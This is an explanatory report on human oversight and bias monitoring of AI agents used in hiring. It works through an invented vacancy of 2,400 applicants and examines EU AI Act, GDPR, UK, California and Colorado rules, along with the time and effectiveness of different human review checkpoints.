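# Human oversight and bias monitoring of AI agents that run hiring

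## What does an AI hiring agent do, and what is there to oversee?

An AI hiring agent is software that works toward a hiring goal over several steps, acting on its own from one step to the next. It may search for candidates, write to them, score their CVs, interview them by chat or voice, reject most of them and book meetings for the rest. Employers have used software to sort applications for years, but an agent also acts on the results, which a person usually did before.

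Human oversight of an AI hiring agent means that people can examine and change what the agent does or is about to do. Bias monitoring means repeatedly measuring, while the agent is in use, whether groups of applicants fare differently, with rules for what happens when the differences grow. Both are hard because employers receive more applications than their staff can read, which is also why they buy agents. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), the hiring-software firm Greenhouse found that 97% of applications never lead to a conversation.

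### One vacancy from start to finish

Suppose an employer has an AI agent run its hiring of customer-service staff, and 2,400 people apply. That is an ordinary number of applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 2,404 applications per position at 156 employers that used the same screening vendor. Of the 2,400 applicants, 1,600 belong to group A and 800 to group B, which can stand for any two groups between which the law forbids discrimination, such as men and women.

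Before anyone applies, the agent turns the job description into a list of criteria, and a mistake at this point is easy to miss. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of research on recruitment systems, gives the example of a search for an engineer in which multilingual work is only a preference. If the agent silently turns that preference into a requirement, it shuts out candidates who lack that experience.

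Next the agent looks for people and contacts them. When a role opens, Workday's recruiting software automatically finds relevant past applicants and current employees. Other agents search external talent pools, send tailored messages, follow up based on the reply and answer questions at any hour. People the agent never contacts may never apply, in which case they are not among the 2,400.

Many employers open the application with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person may legally work in the country. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes these "kill questions" as a static rule that involves no evaluation of the candidate. All 2,400 applicants in the invented vacancy have cleared them. CV scoring does involve evaluation, because the software gives each CV a number for how well it fits the criteria and drops everyone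 below a cut-off. At this stage, 800 applicants from group A and 360 from group B pass.

The agent then chats with those 1,160 people, asks about their experience and the shifts they can work, and scores their answers. That leaves 400 people from group A and 162 from group B. The agent interviews them by voice, asks follow-up questions and scores the transcripts. The 100 people from group A and 36 from group B who pass go to a human recruiter, who is the first person to look at any of the applicants.

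| Stage | Group A | Group B | Total | Dropped at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | |
| Passed CV scoring | 800 | 360 | 1,160 | 1,240 |
| Passed chat screening | 400 | 162 | 562 | 598 |
| Passed voice interview, go to a human | 100 | 36 | 136 | 426 |

The agent sends the rejections, ranks the 136 and books their meetings with the recruiter. A low rank can be as final as a rejection if the recruiter stops reading at number 40, so both count as adverse decisions, meaning decisions that end or worsen an applicant's chances. People hold the last interviews and choose whom to hire, but the paperwork after that can also be automated. Paradox, whose chat software Workday now sells, advertises automated offers as well as interview scheduling in under five minutes.

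To measure whether the agent treated two groups alike, reviewers compare their selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage. The impact ratio divides that rate by the highest group's rate, so if 30% of one group and 50% of another pass, the first group's impact ratio is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

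### Scoring tools, assistants and agents

Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. In *Are AI agents hiring people yet?*, Gulca (2026) criticises "agent washing", the relabelling of chatbots and ordinary automation as agents, and cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that only about 130 vendors sell truly autonomous products. Gulca also wrote that, as of March 2026, no agent was known to run hiring from CV review to onboarding without people. The article was published by eSkill, which sells pre-employment tests and has a commercial interest in playing agents down, but the confusion over the term is real.

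Oversight depends on what happens after the software produces a result. A scoring tool only shows a number or a colour, which doesn't affect an applicant until a person acts on it. An assistant that needs approval drafts the rejection or invitation and holds it until someone clicks to approve it. An agent that acts sends the message without waiting for approval. Zhao and Wei make the same distinctions using levels of permission: a system may observe, recommend, prepare an outside action for approval, or execute the action.

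They treat this ladder as separate from the question of who has authority to hire. A system can contact and interview candidates at the top level of permission while a person still decides who gets the job. The distinction matters when reading a vendor's assurances. "A human makes the final decision" is true of the invented vacancy, where a recruiter chooses among 136 people, even though the agent has already rejected 2,264 others.

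The product's label also doesn't show whether the software makes the decisions, because employers can use the same software in different ways. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who screens candidates with a plain scoring tool, which marks them red, amber or green and shows their answers alongside. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats those red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked to make them.

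### What three vendors sell, and where they put the human

Eightfold AI sells an AI Interviewer that conducts first-round interviews, including coding interviews, asks follow-up questions and passes its assessment to a human interviewer. The company's *AI agents for recruiting* describes agents that can also write and publish the job posting, evaluate applications and schedule interviews, but it is inconsistent about the human's role. In one passage, a recruiter stays in the loop to "review outputs, approve next steps". In another, the agent "doesn't wait for a recruiter to act", and in a third, the process runs continuously in the background while the customer can check in at any point. A buyer would have to learn from the settings whether the agent waits for a recruiter's approval before acting.

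Eightfold promises that every candidate is held to the same standard, but it also advertises that the system can adjust its evaluation parameters to market conditions without anyone reconfiguring it. If the system did this while a vacancy was open, early and late applicants would be judged by different criteria, and the person who approved the original criteria might not find out.

Workday says its Recruiting Agent finds, screens and matches candidates, while its Candidate Experience Agent talks with them. The second agent asks the employer's knockout questions by chat or text and, according to Workday, "instantly qualifies candidates based on your hiring criteria". Workday offers to take over all manual hiring tasks for managers of frontline staff, but the same datasheet states that its AI "never makes autonomous hiring decisions". These claims are consistent only if "hiring decision" means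 choosing whom to employ and excludes choosing whom to stop considering. On that reading, people write the criteria at the start and pick the new employee at the end.

LinkedIn's tools are closer to an assistant that waits for a person. HR Dive reported that its Hiring Assistant prescreens people through LinkedIn's messaging service and evaluates profiles, CVs and answers to screening questions. LinkedIn's engineering head told Computer Weekly that the tool gives evidence for its selections and the recruiter makes the final decision. In a related product, Hiring Pro, the software drafts each message to a candidate and the user reviews and edits it before sending, according to a LinkedIn statement in Social Media Today. This is an approval gate, a point where the software must wait for a person. The gate covers only the messages, however, and a recruiter who reads only the suggested candidates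 learns nothing about those the software passed over.

### How many employers let agents act without review?

There appears to be no independent count of employers that let an AI hiring agent act without review. The most useful independent figure comes from SHRM, the US association for human-resources staff, whose December 2025 survey of HR professionals found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Employers that let an agent act without review are a subset of that group, so 27% is an upper limit for that sample and date. The figure is also a year old, and the market changes quickly. Greenhouse's poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, published in November 2026, put the share of employers already using AI interviews at 52%, but Greenhouse sells hiring software and polled a different population.

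Commercial survey results on human review vary widely. In a 2026 survey of about 1,000 hiring managers by the CV-writing site Resume Genius, 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 65% of employers said AI rejects some candidates before any human review. Zinc, a background-checking platform, found that 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals automated rejections entirely.

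Wording probably explains much of the spread. Resume Genius counted separately the 19% who said AI screened people out by rules that humans had set, whereas a respondent with only a knockout question could honestly have told MyPerfectResume that software rejects people first. Another widely repeated figure, which Gulca also cites, is that three in four companies using AI in hiring let it reject candidates without human oversight. In the underlying answers, which HR Dive reported, 35% said they reject candidates on AI recommendations at any stage and 39% said they do so only at the initial stages. Those add up to about three-quarters, but they may include companies where a person reads the file before the candidate is rejected.

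The ICO's evidence is better than any of these surveys, though it yields no percentage. Its staff examined how more than 30 employers used their tools between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers believed the software only supported their decisions, but the ICO concluded that, in practice, they were using it to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's report, states that the employers volunteered and that the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation, so its findings should not be projected onto the whole economy. Still, if employers commonly mistake their own practice for decision support, surveys that ask them about human review will understate how often software decides alone, and the 6% in particular looks too low.

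### What an agent changes for the people overseeing it

A scoring tool gives a recruiter one kind of output to check, while an agent makes many small decisions, most of which look harmless. It decides, for example, which past applicants to contact, whether a vague answer about weekend shifts deserves a follow-up question, and how many reminders to send before closing a file. In the invented vacancy, the three screening stages alone produce 4,122 pass-or-drop decisions (2,400 on CVs, 1,160 on chats and 562 on interviews). A slight bias at each stage may look unremarkable by itself but still add up for applicants who go through all three.

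The order of the decisions matters as well as their number. Zhao and Wei point out that errors at an early stage limit what later stages can recover. Even a perfect ranking of the finalists cannot bring back a qualified person whom the first search missed. So a careful recruiter at the end of the invented process can correct mistakes about 136 people, but not about the 1,240 who were eliminated at CV scoring.

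Some of an agent's actions are also hard to correct afterwards. Zhao and Wei want any system that acts on the outside world to come with evidence on confirmation, audit and rollback. An employer can restore a database entry, but has no way to take back a rejection once it is sent. It can apologise, but by then the applicant may have taken another job or decided not to trust the second message. An assistant that waits for approval gives the employer a chance to catch the error before the rejection goes out.

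Most rejected applicants never reach a person who might notice that something went wrong. *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact* (Michelle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than 80% of US job seekers had at some time been rejected without speaking to an interviewer. AI cannot account for all of these rejections, since employers rejected people on paper long before they used it, but a person used to read those applications. Employers also get little feedback from these rejections, because a good candidate wrongly dropped at CV scoring goes to work elsewhere and the mistake never shows up in the employer's own results.

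HR staff seem to worry more about AI at the end of the hiring process than at the beginning. In a survey covered by Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Most concerned employers fear AI will gut entry-level jobs*, 61% of respondents would trust AI with keyword-based CV screening, but only 9% would trust it with first-round interviews that carry decision-making power, and 8% would trust it to make hiring decisions for high-volume roles without human oversight. Yet CV screening removes more than half of the applicants for the invented vacancy.

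An employer can involve people in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person decides each case before the software acts. Greenhouse recommends a version of this, in which a recruiter reviews the AI's interview scores before anyone advances or gets declined, which would mean 562 reviews for the invented vacancy. Applicants appear to want something similar. Greenhouse data from 2,832 job seekers, described in Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026), showed that they would accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds by itself while a person watches the overall pattern and steps in when something looks wrong.

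Cost pushes employers towards supervision. Bommasani and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to review some 2,400 applications by hand. That may be too strong, because at three minutes a CV one person could review them all in 120 hours. This is expensive but possible, so an employer that doesn't spend the time is choosing not to.

Spending the time does not guarantee a proper review either, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The manager in the ICO's example is formally in the loop for every rejection, but only glances at the red scores before rejecting those candidates.

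## How much human involvement does the law require?

Whether a manager's glance at the scores marked red is enough depends on which law applies. Under EU and UK data-protection law and California's privacy rules, the rules on automated decisions don't apply if human involvement is real, so it matters how each law defines real involvement. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties for any system meant for recruitment, including human oversight, even if a person makes the final decision.

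### Recruitment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) of that annex covers recruitment and selection, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain why AI systems used in recruitment are classed as high-risk. Recruitment is the main way into the labour market, so a hiring decision can shape someone's career and livelihood, and employers know far more than applicants about the job and the competition for it. The preamble to the EU AI Act adds that these systems can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, disabled people or certain age groups.

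Employers may still use high-risk systems, but both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, take on duties. In hiring, these are usually the vendor and the employer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, context and autonomy, and the provider can build them into the product or specify them for the employer to carry out. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system.

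Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Authority is probably the hardest to supply. A junior recruiter who can see the agent's rejections but can't reopen them lacks the necessary authority. Article 26 leaves the employer free to organise its own staff and resources, so it doesn't specify how many reviewers are needed or what share of decisions they must review.

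Employers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. *Obligations on deployers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also lists a duty to tell people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. This duty covers all 2,400 applicants in the hypothetical vacancy, including those the agent rejects within a minute of their application.

### Does the Act forbid a hiring decision without a human?

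Many summaries of the EU AI Act claim that it requires a human to be involved in any final hiring decision made with AI. *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), an article from the EU's own job-search network, EURES, says that no AI tool can make a final hiring decision "without a qualified human in the loop". The Brussels Times made the same claim a day later in *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026).

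Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a person to approve each rejection. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and override it, which is compatible with an agent that sends rejections by itself while trained staff monitor it and step in when needed.

The last paragraph of *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If Article 14 already required a person to confirm every high-risk decision, this paragraph would add only the second person. It reads much more naturally as a special rule for one technology, and the legislators wrote no similar rule for recruitment.

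The claim has some basis in law. An employer that let an agent reject people without assigning anyone to oversee it would breach Article 26 once the rules apply. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's separate data-protection law, also comes close to what EURES describes.

### A human in the loop does not change the class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, human review doesn't take a hiring system out of the high-risk class. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and having a person in the process doesn't change that purpose. For example, the Commission classes a tool that ranks candidates and gives recruiters a "top 5" as high-risk, even if recruiters are free to override it, because the ranking is still a primary input to the decision. Workday's promise that its AI never makes autonomous hiring decisions therefore has no bearing on whether its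 product is high-risk.

Human involvement can matter indirectly. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. A provider may cite what people do in the process as evidence that the software's task is that limited, but adding a required human sign-off isn't enough. A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption, and profiling includes the automated use of personal data to predict how well someone can perform a task. A CV score for job fit seems to meet that definition.

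The draft is unusually specific about recruitment, and several of its examples match steps in the invented vacancy:

| What the software does | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt |
| Works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job | High-risk |
| Scores written or spoken answers and ranks applicants for interview | High-risk |
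| Schedules interviews or acknowledges applications | Exempt |

A hiring agent does several tasks at once. The European Commission would treat linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, and it names agentic AI as an example. A separate calendar tool that books interviews would remain exempt, but the same function inside an agent that also scores and rejects applicants would probably fall under the high-risk rules. Without this approach, a vendor could avoid the rules by dividing an agent into small modules and claiming an exemption for each.

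None of this is binding, according to the volume on general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. There was no sign of one by early December, when the Commission still presented the May text as a draft. The examples could therefore change, but the point about human involvement seems likely to remain because it follows closely from the Act's own reliance on intended purpose.

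### Why the words on automation bias are hard to enforce

Article 14 is apparently the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that the provision will achieve much as written. Their first objection is that the explicit duty to keep overseers aware of the bias falls on the vendor alone. The vendor controls the instructions and the interface, which can cause the bias if it is confusing. But tiredness, workload, poor training and a lack of accountability for the outcome can also cause it, and the employer controls the workload and most of the rest.

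Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a matching duty into Article 26, since staff can hardly have the "necessary" training if nobody has taught them about a risk named in the Act. They also worry that vendors will treat their own duty as merely one of notification. A vendor could warn about automation bias in the manual and do nothing about a screen that encourages recruiters to approve fifty rejections with one click.

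Proof is a harder problem. Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator would probably look for evidence that the bias had affected decisions. One decision rarely provides that evidence, because a recruiter who confirms the agent's rejection may have read the file and agreed. Psychologists usually demonstrate automation bias in experiments, but re-creating one employer's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony based on records is the only practical option.

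Suppose the recruiter in the invented vacancy had to approve the 426 rejections that follow the voice interviews, and the log showed that this took 20 minutes. That is less than three seconds each, so an expert could safely say that nobody had read the transcripts. But if the recruiter spent two minutes on every file and always agreed with the agent, the expert could not tell from the log whether the recruiter was deferring to the agent or the agent was right.

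No one can say that a reviewer wrongly deferred to the system without knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, below the vendor's own fairness threshold of 0.8. The reviewer may still judge the result fair, because selecting one more woman would have made the numbers equal. EU discrimination law doesn't settle the matter by a fixed ratio, so the vendor, the employer and a court could disagree about what error the reviewer should have caught.

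The argument is most convincing for a single rejected applicant who sues. A regulator examining an employer's whole practice can draw on thousands of decisions, and it need not prove anyone's state of mind if the legal question is what reviewers did. The ICO, for example, reached its conclusion about UK employers by looking at how they used their tools. A rule about what reviewers must do, such as opening the file before they confirm a rejection, would be easier to enforce than one about what they must be aware of.

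### The rules start in December 2027, not August 2026

The high-risk rules for recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Annex III rules, which include those for recruitment.

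Much of the coverage is out of date. EURES and The Brussels Times still gave the August date in articles they published at the end of that month, seven weeks after the amendment.

Legislators delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Vendors therefore still have little detailed guidance on how to satisfy Article 14.

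Some agents may be exempt for longer. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Act will not cover a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Vendors update their agents often, so an agent's exemption could depend on whether a new underlying model or an extra screening stage counts as a significant change.

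The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the practices that have been illegal since February 2025. An interview agent that inferred nervousness from an applicant's voice would risk breaking that ban, and human oversight would not make it lawful.

### When is a score already a decision?

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the delay to the AI Act doesn't affect it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The Court of Justice treats the right as a prohibition, so it binds employers even if no applicant objects.

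An employer may automate the decision only if this is necessary for entering into a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse. An employer that relies on contract or consent must also let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

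The remaining question is whether full automation is necessary. EU data-protection regulators have endorsed guidance that includes an example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and may need full automation to remove the irrelevant ones. The hypothetical vacancy has only 2,400 applications, which one person could read in 120 hours, so automation is hard to justify as necessary rather than just cheaper.

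An employer might try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the formal decision. The guidance requires more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA to provide information about the score and to delete data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding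 whether to enter into a contract. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the Court reasoned, people would lose protection, because the agency would claim not to decide and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

An agent's ranking can work in the same way. Suppose the recruiter reads down the list of 136 finalists and stops at number 40. The recruiter chose only where to stop, while the agent determined which 96 people fell below that point, and no person opened their files. If the recruiter routinely works like this, the ranking looks very much like the decision itself. The case for treating it as the decision is weaker for the first 40, whose files the recruiter reads before deciding, and it would be weaker for everyone if the recruiter regularly chose people from further down.

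SCHUFA doesn't match hiring exactly, because it concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas an employer often controls both the agent and the final choice. This probably weakens the employer's position, since it is responsible for both steps and can't shift responsibility to another company. The Court also set no numerical threshold for when a decision "draws strongly" on a score, so national courts will have to decide that from how recruiters behave.

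In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. They would also let an employer rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have read the CVs and made the decision. These amendments are separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change the GDPR's text. Parliament and the Council must both agree before the wording of Article 22 changes.

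### The UK, California and Colorado

The law firm Ropes & Gray asks who made the decision when an AI tool screens 500 CVs overnight and lists the ten best candidates, and the hiring manager glances at the list and invites all ten. UK and Californian law both try to answer this by defining human involvement.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how much the decision relied on profiling. This is why the ICO treats the manager's quick rejections of red-scored candidates as solely automated. By the same reasoning, the manager in the Ropes & Gray example contributed very little, at least to the 490 rejections.

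Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK employer that doesn't rely on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, no longer needs one of the three narrow exceptions. It may let the agent decide as long as it tells applicants about the decision, lets them respond to it and contest it, and provides human intervention when they ask.

California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret the output, must review and analyse it and any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The manager with the red scores does not meet the review requirement, however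 senior and well trained.

Employers covered by California's privacy act that already use automated decision-making technology in hiring must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify applicants beforehand and explain on request how the technology was used. They must also let applicants opt out, with a large exception for hiring. An employer need not offer the choice if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California therefore doesn't require a person to make the decision.

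Colorado's 2024 AI act, which would have imposed broad duties on employers that use high-risk systems, never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, including employment decisions, so a tool may still be covered even if a person signs off on the result. Human involvement comes mainly after an adverse decision, when the person affected can ask for a review.

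### The tests applied to 2,400 applicants

If the recruiter in the invented vacancy stops at number 40 in the ranking, they haven't read 2,360 of the 2,400 applications, including the 2,264 that the agent rejected earlier. Reading the first 40 carefully can't make up for this, because each applicant's rejection is a separate decision.

| Law | Human involvement it looks for | Position of the 2,264 early rejections |
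|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A person with authority who genuinely considers the case | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK data-protection law | Meaningful involvement in the decision | Allowed with safeguards, if no sensitive data is involved |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | A person who understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Allowed, with notice, access and sometimes an opt-out |
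| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Review on request after an adverse decision | Allowed, with notice and a route to review |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Competent people who can monitor, override and stop the agent | Allowed if such people oversee the early stages |

The GDPR is the most serious obstacle. If the employer can't show that automation was necessary, a person has to consider each rejection before it goes out. At three minutes each, 2,264 reviews would take about 113 hours, and more if the reviewer read whole interview transcripts. Reviewing all 136 finalists instead of 40 would take less than seven hours. This would address the problem in the ranking but wouldn't change the earlier rejections.

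If an employer used the same agent and recruiter in Dublin and London, the early rejections could be unlawful in Dublin but lawful in London, provided that the London applicants could have a person review their rejections. Few might ask for a review, since rejected applicants have little reason to suspect that their scores were wrong. In California, the employer would have to treat the 2,264 rejections as automated even if the recruiter read the remaining files carefully.

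The AI Act would not require anyone to read each of the 2,264 applications. But the recruiter at the end never sees the applications eliminated at CV scoring, so it would be hard to call that recruiter's review effective oversight of the whole agent. The employer would need someone with the authority to examine and stop the earlier stages, but could decide how many applications that person opened.

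## Where can human checkpoints be placed, and what does each one catch?

The AI Act leaves employers to choose the checkpoints, where a person examines what the agent did or is about to do and can change it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The agent may wait for approval before it acts, a person may review the results afterwards, or the agent may work alone until a warning sign, such as low confidence, prompts it to ask for help. An employer can choose a different arrangement for each task, so an agent might book meetings freely but need permission to reject anyone.

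The table shows how long each kind of checkpoint would take in the invented vacancy, assuming three minutes per file and 15 minutes per appeal. The shares of referrals and appeals are made up for illustration.

| Checkpoint | What the reviewer examines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the criteria | One list of requirements, weights and cut-offs | An hour or two |
| Approval gate before rejection | All 2,264 rejections | 113 hours |
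| Referral of uncertain cases | The least certain 10% of rejections, 226 files | 11 hours |
| Sampled review of rejections | 60 files chosen at random | 3 hours |
| Review of the shortlist | 136 finalists | 7 hours |
| Appeals | 45 files, if 2% of rejected applicants appeal | 11 hours |
| Power to stop the agent | Totals, alerts and complaints | Little until someone uses it |

### Approving the criteria before the agent starts

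The reviewer sees how the agent turned the job description into requirements, and can correct them before anyone has applied. This is the best time to catch a preference that has become a requirement, or a rule that excludes one group and has little to do with the job. A rule against gaps in employment, for instance, would count against people who left work to raise children. One bad criterion can affect all 2,400 applicants, and the time it takes to check the requirements doesn't depend on how many people apply.

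The reviewer can't tell from the list how the agent will apply it. For example, the agent might count call-centre work as "experience with customers" but ignore five years of bar work. Running the agent on old applications first would expose some of these misreadings.

The approval also goes out of date when the vendor changes the agent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks them to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in the system's logic can make reviewers' training obsolete.

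In the UK, approving the criteria doesn't count as meaningful involvement in the decisions that follow. The ICO reasons that people configure a scoring model long before it scores anyone, so their work can't change the outcome for a particular applicant.

### An approval gate before outreach or rejection

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval before an agent does anything irreversible. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives sending communications as an example, which in hiring would include invitations and rejections.

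Before outreach, the reviewer sees the draft message, the search filters and the people the agent plans to contact. They can catch a misleading claim about pay or a filter that is too narrow, but they can't see whom the search missed unless the agent reports how many people each filter removed. Checking 300 profiles one by one would take 15 hours. Approving the filters and message template takes minutes and probably prevents most of the same mistakes.

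An approval gate before rejection is the only checkpoint where a person can examine every rejection before the applicant hears about it. At 20 files an hour, this would take 113 hours, with 62 for CV scoring, 30 for chat screening and 21 for voice interviews. If 5% of the rejections are wrong, that is about 113 people, so a reviewer who misses none would find about one per hour. That doesn't seem an excessive use of time, but in its work with employers the ICO found the tension between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable when employers were rejecting people.

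A reviewer who reads files one at a time can spot a misread qualification but may not notice that the agent rejects one group more often than it should, because each rejection may look defensible by itself. This checkpoint also depends on reviewers disagreeing with the agent when it is wrong, which they often fail to do.

Employers can make rejections easier to undo without having a person approve each one. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates actions that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft, from those that are hard to undo, such as a final submission. Who authorised an action doesn't affect whether it can be reversed. If the agent saved each rejection as a draft and sent it two days later, people would have time to catch errors at the other checkpoints.

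The employer also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. IMDA advises denying the agent's action by default. In hiring, this should mean that the application stays open. If the software closed every application that nobody had reviewed in time, applicants would be rejected because of a backlog.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

The agent can also decide most cases alone and refer the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which an agent refers a case if any of these conditions holds:

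- its estimated probability of success is below a set threshold;
- the action is irreversible;
- the cost exceeds a set budget.

The guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so the full rule would refer all 2,264 rejections and the employer would again spend 113 hours. To save time, the employer has to drop the condition about irreversible actions and rely on the agent's confidence.

The reviewer then sees borderline files, such as an ambiguous CV or a score just below the cut-off. Suppose the agent refers the 226 rejections it is least sure about. These would include all 113 wrong rejections if the agent's confidence tracked its mistakes perfectly, but only about 11, as in a random sample of the same size, if its confidence were unrelated to its mistakes.

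Referring only low-confidence decisions to a reviewer is worse at catching some errors than picking files at random. Suppose the agent wrongly treats a driving licence as a requirement and rejects 40 people without one. Its confidence score measures how sure it is that an applicant fails the criterion, not whether the criterion should be there. Because these applicants do lack a licence, the agent would be almost certain about every rejection, and none of the 40 would reach the reviewer.

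Safin and Balta therefore distinguish a fixed pause, which happens at a set step however confident the agent is, from an escalation, which depends on the agent's own assessment. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) identifies the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases as a flawed assumption about oversight. Automated systems often can't judge the limits of their own abilities, and even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way for it to hand over the case.

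*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to software-writing agents, recommends sampling both the cases monitoring flagged and those it didn't. The advice applies equally well to hiring. In the invented vacancy, the agent would reject 2,038 applicants without referring them to a person, and reading 60 of those rejections would take three hours. Without such a sample, the employer would depend on complaints to learn about mistakes the agent made confidently.

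### Reading a random sample of rejections

In a sampled review, a person reads a random selection of applicant files the agent has already decided on, preferably without seeing its scores, and judges whether each applicant should have passed. The selection has to be random because a sample of only the highest-scoring rejections, for example, would mostly show how the agent handles applicants who narrowly failed.

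If 5% of rejections are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 - 0.95^60). The size of the pool hardly affects this chance. The ICO describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading the 9,900 or so unsuccessful applications at three minutes each would take 495 hours, but reading a sample of 60 would take three.

But the reviewer may not recognise the error. If they notice only half of the wrong rejections, they have a 2.5% chance of finding one in each file, and the chance of finding at least one in 60 files falls to 1 - 0.975^60, about 78%.

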